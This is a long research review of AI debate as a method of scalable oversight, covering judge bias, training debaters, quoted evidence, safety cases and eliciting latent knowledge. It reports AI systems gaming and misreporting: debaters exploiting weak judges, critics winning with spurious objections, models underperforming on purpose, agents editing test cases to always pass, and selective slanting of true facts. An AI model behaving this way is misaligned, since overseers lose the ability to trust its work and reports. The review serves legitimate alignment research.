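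Different kinds of judges can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that in 84 cases where a specialised scoring model was confident and wrong, three general language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% to 97% of their verdicts. For debates, *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found that leading models often agree strongly about the quality of arguments, partly because they belong to the same families, and that their agreement is not a reliable guide to accuracy.

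A plausible explanation can mislead a judge even when the judge can see the evidence. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 models an image, a question and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but only 29.7% when they saw an ordinary one. Arguments written to be persuasive had about the same effect. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when given explanations.

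The judges also rejected fewer right answers (12.6%, down from 23.3%), so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and an audit of accuracy alone would barely have shown the change. The explanations mainly made the judges more willing to accept any answer, without clearly affecting how well they could tell right from wrong. But nobody argued against the explanations, so the set-up resembles a one-turn consultancy. The critics in the May 2026 study provided the missing scepticism, at least for judges that checked the critics' claims.

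### People and models judging the same arguments

Models can match people closely on some tasks. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that 27 of 54 models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Yang and colleagues found the same for their best judge on a sample from that task. But when models compared pairs of answers on a broad range of subjects, the best model agreed with people less than people agreed with each other (0.75 versus 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

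*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared how people and models rated the same debate speeches. Some models agreed with the people as closely as the people agreed with each other, but strong models tended to give lower scores. The ratings also measured the quality of each speech, not which side was right.

People and six models judged Liu and colleagues' detective debates. But the people never saw the rewritten arguments that had not changed any model's judgment, so the experiment can't show whether a model's reaction predicts a person's.

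In the most direct comparison, Carro and colleagues had one person and two models in each group judge the same debate. Judges who started with the false general belief were less accurate than those who started with the true one, by 27 to 32 points among people and 62 to 66 among models. An experimenter who relied on these models would have greatly overestimated how much a person's starting belief affects the verdict.

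## What debaters learn when trained to win

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers told a language model to argue and then measured how a judge evaluated the arguments. But debate is proposed as a training method, and a model trained to win may behave differently from one merely instructed to argue. Even if every equilibrium of the game is honest, training might never reach one.

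### Forgetting how to refute a lie

Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that honest debaters would lose the ability to refute lies. In an invented example of how this could happen, some debaters lie, some are honest and can refute lies, and some are honest but can't. Against liars, honest debaters win 80% of the time if they can refute lies and 30% of the time if they can't. When two honest debaters meet, each has an even chance of winning.

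At first, debaters who can refute lies eliminate the liars. Once nobody lies, the ability to refute lies earns no reward, so training does nothing to preserve it. Liars would still lose more often than they win while at least 40% of debaters can refute lies. Below 40%, liars win more often than they lose, so they spread until refuting them becomes worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats. The rewards don't indicate that lying is about to return, because any honest population with at least 40% refuters is at an equilibrium.

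A debater trained close to an equilibrium may still lie often. Suppose training leaves it one percentage point short of its best possible win rate. If each lie lowers its chance of winning by 20 points, it can lie on at most 5% of questions. But in the sampling protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, with three levels of splitting and a ρ of 4, a lie may lower that chance by only 1/64, or about 1.6 points, in a single run. The same shortfall then allows it to lie on up to 64% of questions.

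That protocol should still be easier to train than prover-estimator debate. Because Bob has a dominant strategy, his updates can all push in the same direction, whereas in prover-estimator debate Alice's next update may reward whatever beats an outdated Bob. Bob could still forget the strategy if Alice never lies, because she then wins every run and he gets the same reward for careful and careless checking.

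### Learning to quote the evidence

Researchers at Anthropic tried training debaters in 2023, but this didn't make judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues had more success a year later with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They first trained it to imitate transcripts of debates by people and GPT-4, then had it debate itself. At each turn it wrote two speeches for the same side, and training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in that side.

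On 433 new questions, the model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a consultant, which argues without an opponent. It convinced the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

The judge could see the story only through quotations. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from it, while the consultant quoted about 70% fewer, and almost all the quotations in the consultant's second speech repeated those in its first. Versions of the debater that won more often before the training judge also won more often before a different judge, GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.98. For the consultants the correlation was 0.51, so they had partly learned what persuaded one particular judge.

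The results showed little evidence that refuting the opponent mattered. The judge was right 68% of the time after hearing one consultant, 75% after reading speeches from two consultants who hadn't seen each other's arguments, and 77% after a debate. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from letting the judge compare two cases.

### Mathematics with a weaker judge

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained debaters on problems that the judge could read in full. One debater, Alice, solved a problem like those in math competitions, the other, Bob, argued that her solution was wrong, and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. The debaters were copies of a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own, and Alice solved slightly fewer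 at first but soon solved more.

| Source of Alice's reward | Her peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, after reading her solution | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading her solution and Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the correct answers. That gain is only two percentage points, measured across three runs without Bob and four with him. The statistics also treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates how certain the result is.

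The more important difference appeared after the peak. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy declined as she learned to exploit the judge, and the judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. One kind of exploit appeared in about 90% of her solutions before training was a third complete. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak. On a task with no answer key, nobody could tell when to stop training, so a method that doesn't get worse with more training is very useful.

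Exploits spread quickly because a debater can use the same weakness in the judge on every problem, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model trained on correct answers did much worse on new problems, but the model trained on the judge's opinion still won the judge's approval on them.

The experiment also tested for cycles by matching each version of Alice against versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. Alice stopped improving about 40% of the way through training and Bob about 25%, with no clear cycling. The matched versions were only 5% of the training run apart, so the test could have missed a slow cycle. This game also removes one cause of forgetting, because Bob earns his reward by attacking every solution, right or wrong, and so never stops practising.

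### An honest solver and a dishonest critic

In one setup, Bob was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often confirmed them early in training but rarely did by the end. In another, he was instructed only to argue against Alice, and he ended up behaving the same way in both. Some of his criticisms identified real gaps in her reasoning, while others were quibbles about the problem's wording.

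Kenton and colleagues don't regard Bob's dishonesty as a failure, because they discard him after training and use only Alice's first answer. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. Requiring honesty only from Alice is a weaker goal than the original hope that both debaters would be honest at equilibrium. It also depends on limiting the length of Bob's criticisms. In early runs without a limit, he won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The main runs used limits of 50 to 150 words, which may have kept him from explaining subtle mistakes.

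Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment with a less reassuring result. It trained a smaller model on easier mathematics, also with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Both can happen because training responds to differences in reward. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 98% of wrong solutions and 90% of right ones. The judge is then nearly useless for checking an answer, but it still accepts 10% of right solutions and only 2% of wrong ones, so the solver is five times as likely to win by being right.

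In another test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward Bob for the truth. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when that was the only task, but improved only slowly when the task was to convince the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. This is a problem for the assumption that honesty wins, because being able to identify a wrong solution did not make it easy to convince the judge.

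### Whether training the critic helps

Letting Alice reply to Bob helped when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffing, and the judge often believed him. When Alice could reply, the weakened judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and Alice's accuracy came close to her accuracy with the normal judge and no reply. The extra turn did not help the normal judge. Earlier experiments with untrained debaters mostly found that later turns made no difference, but later turns may matter more once debaters have learned to bluff.

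Arcadia Alignment, a research group, questioned whether the critic needs training. Instead of training, it generated many arguments and kept those the judge scored highest, which takes less compute. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge scored highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop, but choosing the most damaging criticisms produced no clear further gain.

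Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because, in their preliminary trials, debate with a critic that didn't learn did no better than training without a critic. The two results may be compatible. Arcadia chose among arguments that the model already produced for each question, whereas training can discover a trick on one problem and apply it to thousands of others. A critic that never changes would not adapt to such tricks. Arcadia also didn't rule out a small benefit from stronger criticism, and noted that it might appear only once the solver had learned to beat an ordinary critic.

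### Choosing the side the judge prefers

In the mathematics experiments, Alice chose her own answers, but each question had a correct answer that the judge could often recognise. On moral and other contested questions, a debater may do better by agreeing with the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) described a judge to the models they tested, and the models often switched to the side that judge would favour. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they expected no opponent, while two OpenAI models did so more often when they expected one.

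This shows what the models expected to persuade the judge, but not whether those expectations were correct. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and didn't take on the role described to the debaters. All four models were still more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which Carro and colleagues take as support for the assumption that honesty wins.

The judge's own opinions may explain much of this advantage. In debates where both sides spoke at once, about 85% of the verdicts on a typical question went to the same side, whichever debater argued for it. If the judge and the debaters shared many opinions, the debaters would win more often when they argued for what they believed, even if sincerity made no difference to how well they argued.

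### Arguments that the debaters never try

A debater can learn only from arguments it tries. If a model produces the winning refutation once in 10,000 attempts, and training samples eight attempts per question, the refutation will appear on fewer than one question in 1,000. A model could also deliberately avoid good arguments so that training doesn't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking.

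Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied small models that underperformed on purpose. In one experiment, they trained a critic to accept false claims about health even though it could identify the correct answers, then rewarded it for catching those claims. It caught 8% at first. With a perfect judge, it caught about 74% by the end of training and was still improving, while a critic that hadn't been trained to accept false claims had levelled off near 90%. The weaker the judge, the larger the gap between the two critics.

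In a second experiment, two debaters had instructions to answer badly on health questions and normally on everything else. They didn't hide this behaviour well and the judge usually penalised it, but training still fixed the health answers more slowly than the others, and longer debates slowed it further. This happened because what the debaters learned on other subjects had stopped carrying over to health, which made up only about 14% of the training questions. Without the instructions, learning carried over almost perfectly. When Brown and colleagues raised health's share to half, the models improved equally fast on health and other subjects.

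Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers on every problem, but Alice learned to ignore the instruction after about a fifth of the training. Underperformance on a single subject seems harder to remove. It also seems harder to notice, because average accuracy can be high even when accuracy on a rare subject is low.

### From a debate game to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving outline a four-step safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. The safety case excludes questions that involve value judgments.

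1. At any approximate equilibrium of the debate game, the agent is wrong on at most a small fraction of questions.
2. Training has reached such an equilibrium.
3. The agent's error rate stays low while the company uses it.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The four researchers don't think anyone can make this argument convincingly yet. They wrote it to find out what evidence is missing.

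**Obfuscation.** The first step requires a protocol in which obfuscated arguments don't win. The mathematics experiments don't test this, because the debates had at most three turns and nobody split a claim into sub-claims. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou did train language models to play prover-estimator debate, using reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers. Their subtitle describes the work as a study of "incentive misalignment". According to the sketch, a liar could also give the same word different meanings in different sub-claims, and prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to expose this.

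**Good human input.** The first step also assumes that people make few systematic errors on the questions that reach them, and that the model substituting for them adds few of its own. Kenton and colleagues used a general-purpose model as the judge, so their results don't show whether either assumption holds. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, the people whose judgments improved heard debaters that hadn't been trained to win. Another danger in the sketch is that the substitute judge might deliberately misrepresent human judgment to help the system in training.

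**Exploration.** For the second step, the developers need evidence that the debaters haven't left much better strategies untried. The sketch calls the lack of a reliable way to get this evidence a major gap. It suggests, among other things, freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob. If her reward hardly falls, it probably didn't depend on Bob missing good arguments. Kenton and colleagues ran a weak version of this test by comparing earlier and later opponents, with mildly encouraging results. But the test would miss arguments that both copies of the model avoid. The debate runs levelled off below the 77.3% that the same model reached with correct answers. Either training missed better strategies, or the judge didn't reward the additional correct answers enough.

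**Continued training.** The third step relies on debating the agent's answers and actions throughout its use and retraining it regularly. None of these experiments did this, but Kenton and colleagues' main result is relevant because continued training helps only if it doesn't gradually teach the agent to exploit the judge. The finished paper must also pass several separate debates, but a systematic error by the judge could let a flawed paper pass them all.

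**Low stakes.** The fourth step assumes that serious sabotage would take many bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 200 actions in a run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage takes at least ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 25,000. But an agent that behaved perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth would have the same average error rate. The developers would therefore need evidence about how errors cluster, which average accuracy on mathematics problems can't provide.

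## Tying arguments to evidence the judge can check

If debaters can produce the same transcripts in two different worlds, the judge will give the same verdicts in both. Evidence that nobody can fake lets the verdicts differ, because it makes some transcripts possible in only one world. For example, a debater can quote a sentence from a document only if the document contains it.

A judge can also learn from what a debater leaves out, as in the economists' models. If Alice has a lease and says it allows dogs but never quotes the clause, the clause probably doesn't exist.

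### One pixel

The 2018 cat-or-dog game shows how useful a single piece of evidence can be. Each debater may reveal only one pixel of the hidden photograph, which seems far too little to identify an animal.

Irving and colleagues explain why the limit hardly matters. Alice can say that a certain pixel is green. If it isn't, Bob can reveal it and win. If Bob doesn't reveal it, the judge can assume it is green. Alice could describe fifty pixels this way, and Bob would need to reveal only one that she described falsely to win. If he reveals none, the judge can learn the colours of all fifty without seeing any of them.

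This works only if Bob wants to expose Alice, which he won't if both have chosen the same false answer. A pixel also shows only its own colour, not whether the green is an eye or grass.

Irving and colleagues suggested playing the same game with a hidden Wikipedia page and a limit of one word. They also imagined debates about the whole internet or a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky, in which the debaters would reveal the small parts that matter.

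### Quotations from a hidden story

Most of the later experiments with evidence used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Judges can't answer from general knowledge, because the stories are invented.

The first results were disappointing. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), writers argued for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters and supported it with one to three short quotations. Judges had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, with the story on the screen. On about half of the questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations added, and 71.7% with the arguments added as well. The other questions showed the same pattern.

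The arguments may have failed to help judges because nobody had answered the other side's. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore paid professional writers to add rebuttals and gave the judges five minutes, but the arguments still didn't help. Reviewers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, so poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason.

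In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges couldn't see the story. Each debater could quote up to 250 characters of it per turn, and the website highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were exact. Debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average. Consultants revealed 5.8%, yet their judges made more mistakes. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters needed fewer quotations because a claim becomes more credible when an opponent who has read the story doesn't refute it. A claim about an unrevealed pixel gains credibility in the same way. Without an opponent, the judge had to get the evidence from the consultant. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, a dishonest consultant had withheld something crucial.

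These debaters were people. When GPT-4 played the same roles, judges did about equally well with debate (78%) and consultancy (80%), partly because GPT-4 quoted little and often repeated itself. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. At each turn, their strongest debaters wrote 16 versions of an argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade. A program compared every quotation with the story and marked it verified or unverified.

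| Experiment | Accuracy in the comparison condition | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 73.3% (quotations without arguments) | 71.7% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 74.8% (quotations without arguments) | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | 78% (consultancy) | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | 54% (consultancy) | 76% |

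These results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. The 2022 experiments tested whether adding arguments to quotations helped judges who could also search the story. The later ones tested whether judges did better when an adviser faced an opponent than when the adviser was alone. Khan and colleagues also asked judges to answer without help, and human judges were right 60% of the time and model judges 48%.

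Khan and colleagues' most encouraging result was that the judge found the right answer more often when the debaters were better at winning. They ranked 20 debaters by how often each won, which requires no answer key, and then measured the judge's accuracy when each debater argued against a copy of itself. With consultants, the judge was right less often when the consultant was more persuasive. The more persuasive debaters tended to use more genuine quotations and fewer invented ones, which may partly explain why the judge did better with them.

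Two things weaken this result. The models had learned a preference for honesty in earlier training and often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, so models more willing to lie might have narrowed the gap. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the model judge accepted a lone consultant's answer about 90% of the time, which makes consultancy look especially bad.

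### Whether the quotations did the work

Khan and colleagues also ran debates in which the debaters could use only quotations or only arguments. GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, did worst with arguments alone, better with both, and best with quotations alone. Parrish and colleagues' human judges also did slightly better without the arguments. In these experiments, the arguments seem to have helped the liar more than the honest debater.

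This supports an objection to the whole line of research, which is that debate may have helped only by showing judges parts of a text they couldn't otherwise see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage, and concludes that some of the gains come from finding evidence rather than checking answers better. Michael said in his talk that tests on expert questions with no hidden text had not produced positive results.

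The objection is largely right about what the experiments measured. A current model could read one of these stories in seconds, so hiding it from the judge no longer resembles supervising a stronger system. But finding evidence is still useful. The record of a long research project may be too large for any judge to read, and an opponent has a reason to look for the passage that the other side left out. The experiments give little reason to think debate helps when the judge has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

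### Programs and instruments

Khan and colleagues expect other subjects to need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics and experimental data for physics. They point out that without any verified evidence, a debater could invent a whole story in which the wrong answer is right.

For software, the equivalent of a pixel is an input that makes the program fail. In the May 2026 experiments on code, a good critic could give the judge such an input. Anyone can run the program on that input and look at the output, so the judge doesn't have to trust the critic or understand the whole program.

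A test is good evidence only if the debaters can't change it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes AI systems that edited the test cases to always pass instead of solving the problem. In some cases, the systems went on to behave dishonestly in tasks unrelated to programming. The judge therefore needs to run a copy of the tests that neither debater can alter.

In the proofs, the oracle *O* can be a person, a measuring instrument or, as Chen and colleagues note, a database such as the web. Flattery can't change a thermometer's reading, and a database can easily answer the millions of questions that the protocol for uncertain answers could require. But if the thermometer always reads two degrees too high, an honest debater has to defend that incorrect reading.

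### Proofs, and critics of critics

Formal proofs, which a program such as Lean can check, leave the least room for persuasion, but people still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they wanted. For example, a sorting program can be proved to always return a sorted list even if it always returns an empty list.

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't check directly. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model at the Chinese company DeepSeek to check such proofs. Experts gave each proof in the training data a score *s* of 1 if it was rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor gaps and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The checker wrote a list of problems and gave its own score *s*′, for which it received

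1 − |*s*′ − *s*|

Under this reward, a checker that correctly scores a proof 0.5 gets full marks even if it invents the gap it cites. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the criticisms too, and trained a second model to judge whether the problems were real and justified the score. They multiplied the checker's reward by this second rating, so an invented problem could reduce the reward to zero. The average quality of the checker's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, those quality ratings came from the second model, and the checker had been trained to get high ratings from it.

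They then trained a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. The proof counted for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%. A model that wrote a worthless proof could still earn the 24% by correctly explaining what was wrong with it, but would earn nothing if it called the proof rigorous.

As the proofs got harder, the researchers generated many criticisms of each one and had models vote on whether the criticisms were correct. In the last two rounds of training, these votes replaced human labels. Experts judged that the finished model, using a large amount of computation per problem, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They also gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

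*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* calls this method "debate-like" because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. But the critic was rewarded for being accurate, not for winning, so unlike the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026, it had no reason to attack a correct proof. Rewarding accuracy requires labels, which here came originally from mathematicians. The training therefore aimed at what experts would conclude about a proof, which in mathematics is usually very close to the truth.

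### True evidence that misleads

Debaters who can't fake evidence can still choose which evidence to show. In a hypothetical example, a town has 100 daily readings of lead in its water and wants to know whether a filter works. Lead exceeds the limit on exactly 10 of those days if the filter works and on exactly 50 if it's faulty. Alice correctly says it works, and Bob says it's faulty. Each may show the judge three readings. Alice shows three genuine readings below the limit, and Bob shows three genuine readings above it.

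Suppose the judge starts at even odds and treats the six readings as a random sample. Three bad days out of six are much more likely with a faulty filter than a working one, so the judge becomes about 96% sure that it is faulty. But this ignores how Bob chose his readings. He could have found three bad days whether the filter worked or not, so showing them proves nothing. A judge who realised this would stay at 50%, which is safer but leaves open whether the filter is faulty.

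The rules can fix this by making Bob commit to specific claims, as a debater does by naming a pixel's colour. Suppose he has to list the 50 days on which he says lead exceeded the limit. At least 40 of the entries are false, and Alice can prove the list wrong by showing the judge the reading for just one of them. If the filter really were faulty, Bob could write a correct list and Alice would have no false entry to show.

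Research offers many chances for this kind of selection. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* mentions an AI agent that calculates hundreds of statistics about subgroups and reports the most surprising one. If an agent tests 200 subgroups with no real effect, about ten will be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Anyone who reruns the code will get the reported number, so the opponent has to show the judge the other tests, which requires a complete record of what the agent did.

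Language models already slant true information without being told to. In one experiment, *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave models six facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable, and asked for a short summary. When they were also given a goal, such as increasing enrolment at a university, the 12 models and settings tested still included almost all the same facts. But they put favourable facts ahead of unfavourable ones more often, by 4 to 17 percentage points, and all of them described the facts in more favourable terms. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 could become "just $8,900". The study did not measure how the summaries affected readers. With only six facts, the models also had little reason to omit any, whereas a debater who can show 3.5% of a story has to omit nearly everything.

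When persuaders are free to lie, they rarely limit themselves to misleading truths. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found misleading statements without any false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. A quotation checker would take away the easier option of lying, so debaters trained with one would have more reason to learn to mislead by quoting selectively. Telling judges to punish selective quotation may not be enough, because raters in that study agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category.

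A debate can reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater often has many true arguments that would win, and can choose among them for another purpose. If a company has a hundred safety violations, a debater could prove that violations exist by citing only those at one factory, and the judge might then blame that factory's manager. Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for doubly-efficient debate. A debater can shift each probability it reports by too little to affect the verdict, but over many steps the shifts can reveal substantial information about an unrelated question. They propose checking for shifts that persist across steps, which limits this tactic but doesn't remove it.

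### What the evidence implies

The judge still has to decide what the evidence means. One question in the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues was about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship says its masters will be displeased if the captives arrive damaged. The honest writer added that the story never mentions bounty hunters, a claim that a single quotation could refute but no short quotation could prove. The other writer argued, without quoting any mention of them, that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The judge had to decide whether that inference was reasonable, which rechecking the quotation couldn't settle.

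For many questions, the last disagreement is about something that a debater can't quote, measure or run. In a social science project, two debaters may agree on every number and still disagree about whether a modelling choice was reasonable. Khan and colleagues also note that stronger models may have learned things in training that they can't easily cite or verify with any tool. The judge would then have only the models' explanations to go on.

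## Questions whose reasons the judge cannot understand

When a debater can't support a claim with a quotation or a measurement, they have to explain it, and the explanation may depend on ideas the judge doesn't know. The debate may still work, because people can sometimes check that a conclusion follows without knowing what it means.

### Checking an inference without knowing the words

Irving and colleagues imagined a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute until it concerns one inference, which might come from category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics:

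1. The free functor from sets to groups is left adjoint to a forgetful functor.
2. A forgetful functor is unique.
3. A left adjoint is unique.
4. So the free functor from sets to groups is unique.

Both debaters accept the first three statements, and Alice rejects the fourth. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that she is wrong, because the argument has a familiar form. If the prize goes to the mayor's oldest child, there is only one mayor, and nobody has two oldest children, then only one person gets the prize. Alice can't switch to rejecting statement 3, because she has already said that the first mistake is in statement 4.

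The word "unique" shows how this could go wrong. When mathematicians call left adjoints unique, they mean that any two are interchangeable, not that only one exists. If Bob used that sense in statement 3 and the everyday sense in statement 4, his conclusion would be false, but the judge would see the same word twice and accept it. Alice could explain this trick to almost anyone, but to expose a different one she might have to teach the judge the whole theory. Irving and colleagues expected their example to leave readers uneasy, and they didn't know whether people are good at checking statements full of unfamiliar words.

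Irving and colleagues also considered a judge who can follow each step but not the whole debate, such as one who can understand only three of its 100 statements at a time. In theory this is enough if each statement includes whatever the next step needs. In the debate about primes, a judge who sees Alice split a count of 11 into 6 and 5 can check the addition without remembering that she started from 26. But they thought that people who judged this way might make more mistakes.

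### Reasons that don't come in steps

The inference about functors follows a rule that anyone can apply, but experts often can't state the rules they use. A programmer may be sure that some code will be hard to maintain but be able to say little about why, except that similar code was hard to maintain.

A debater in this position could cite its record. If it has accurately predicted how much upkeep 500 programs would need, the judge has a good reason to believe its next prediction. But this works only if someone eventually sees the outcomes. A record also can't settle a debate between two copies of the same model, since both have the same record and one may now be lying.

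Some conclusions depend on a way of weighing evidence that the judge doesn't know. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test for it is wrong 1% of the time. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, but a judge who has never studied probability might say 99%. An honest debater can correct this by explaining that if 10,000 people take the test, about 100 healthy people and one sick person will test positive. Irving and colleagues thought that more complex arguments might rely on methods that no human has studied. A debater would first have to convince the judge that such a method is sound, which might be impossible.

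### Averages and random processes

Statistical claims can be awkward to debate even when the judge understands them. If Alice states the average income of a million households, Bob can challenge her only by having her halve the group repeatedly, which takes 20 splits to reach a single household. The debaters also have to describe each group in terms the judge understands.

Simulations are harder. If each state fully determines the next, the debaters can keep halving the simulation, as they did with the range of primes, until they disagree about only one step. This fails when chance affects each step, because Alice can choose the random outcomes.

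For example, suppose the water in a reservoir is equally likely to rise or fall by a centimetre each day, and Alice wants the judge to expect a flood. She presents a simulation in which the water rises on 70 days out of 100. Each day's change looks plausible on its own, so Bob can't point to a wrong step, even though a fair simulation would have 70 or more rises only about four times in 100,000.

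Bob can win this debate by counting the rises. Irving and colleagues expected honest debaters to find a revealing statistic like this in some cases but not all. Bob could instead present a second simulation with no flood, but a liar could do the same to discredit a fair simulation. The designers could also fix the random numbers in advance. Debaters would then have to predict the exact result of those numbers, which real systems probably couldn't learn to do for a chaotic process.

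Irving and colleagues left this problem open in 2018. The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues partly solves it by using random draws that neither debater can rig, but it saves effort only when small shifts in the probabilities barely change the result.

### What the AI knows and can't show

In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) described a more general obstacle. He calls information accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that correctly answers the questions people can check would also provide it, and inaccessible otherwise. For example, people can check what a bank statement says, but perhaps not how much money they really have. In another of his examples, which applies directly to debate, people can find out whether an argument is convincing, but perhaps not whether it is correct.

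Christiano helped invent debate, but he didn't find it very plausible that debate alone could keep working as AI systems become more capable. He expected the systems to eventually have important knowledge that debate would never bring out.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan and carries out the plan whose video looks best to people. Under one plan, somebody replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. The video looks fine, but to predict it, the system presumably had to work out that the diamond would be gone.

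The three researchers want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" One kind of reporter would translate what the system knows. Another would answer with what a person would believe after watching the video. The two give the same answer whenever people can tell what happened, so training on those cases can't distinguish between them. In debate terms, the translator gives the fact and the other reporter gives the judge's answer.

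Debate might help by teaching people enough to recognise thefts that would otherwise fool them. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that this works as well as possible and produces AI assistants that honestly explain whatever they discover. They object that explaining may take much more computation than predicting. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold could take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. With the same amount of computation, the assistants would then understand less than the system that guards the diamond. A reporter that gave the answer of the best-informed human would pass every test but still miss a theft that relied on something the assistants couldn't explain.

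This argument is about the resources debate would need. It doesn't show that the truth would lose a debate between systems with enough computing power. Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more resources than unsafe training, because they worry that somebody will otherwise build the unsafe system. Irving and colleagues partly answered this in 2018 by suggesting that people may not want to rely on answers nobody can explain. If the world can wait for systems that can explain themselves, debate could still deliver most of the benefits.

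A second difficulty is that the system may not think in terms of diamonds and rooms at all, and more computing power might not fix this. Christiano and colleagues worry most about cases in which its concepts don't correspond neatly to human ones. Alice might then know, in her own terms, that the diamond is gone but be unable to support her claim with anything the judge recognises, while Bob only has to point at the video. The researchers hope that people who saw the right translation between the two sets of concepts would quickly recognise it, but they couldn't say how.

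### Expert questions and a weak judge

Researchers can't yet test debates about ideas that no human could grasp, but they can use a judge who knows much less than the debaters. Carro and colleagues did this with human judges and hid nothing from them. Debate helped, but the questions involved no difficult concepts. One was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights.

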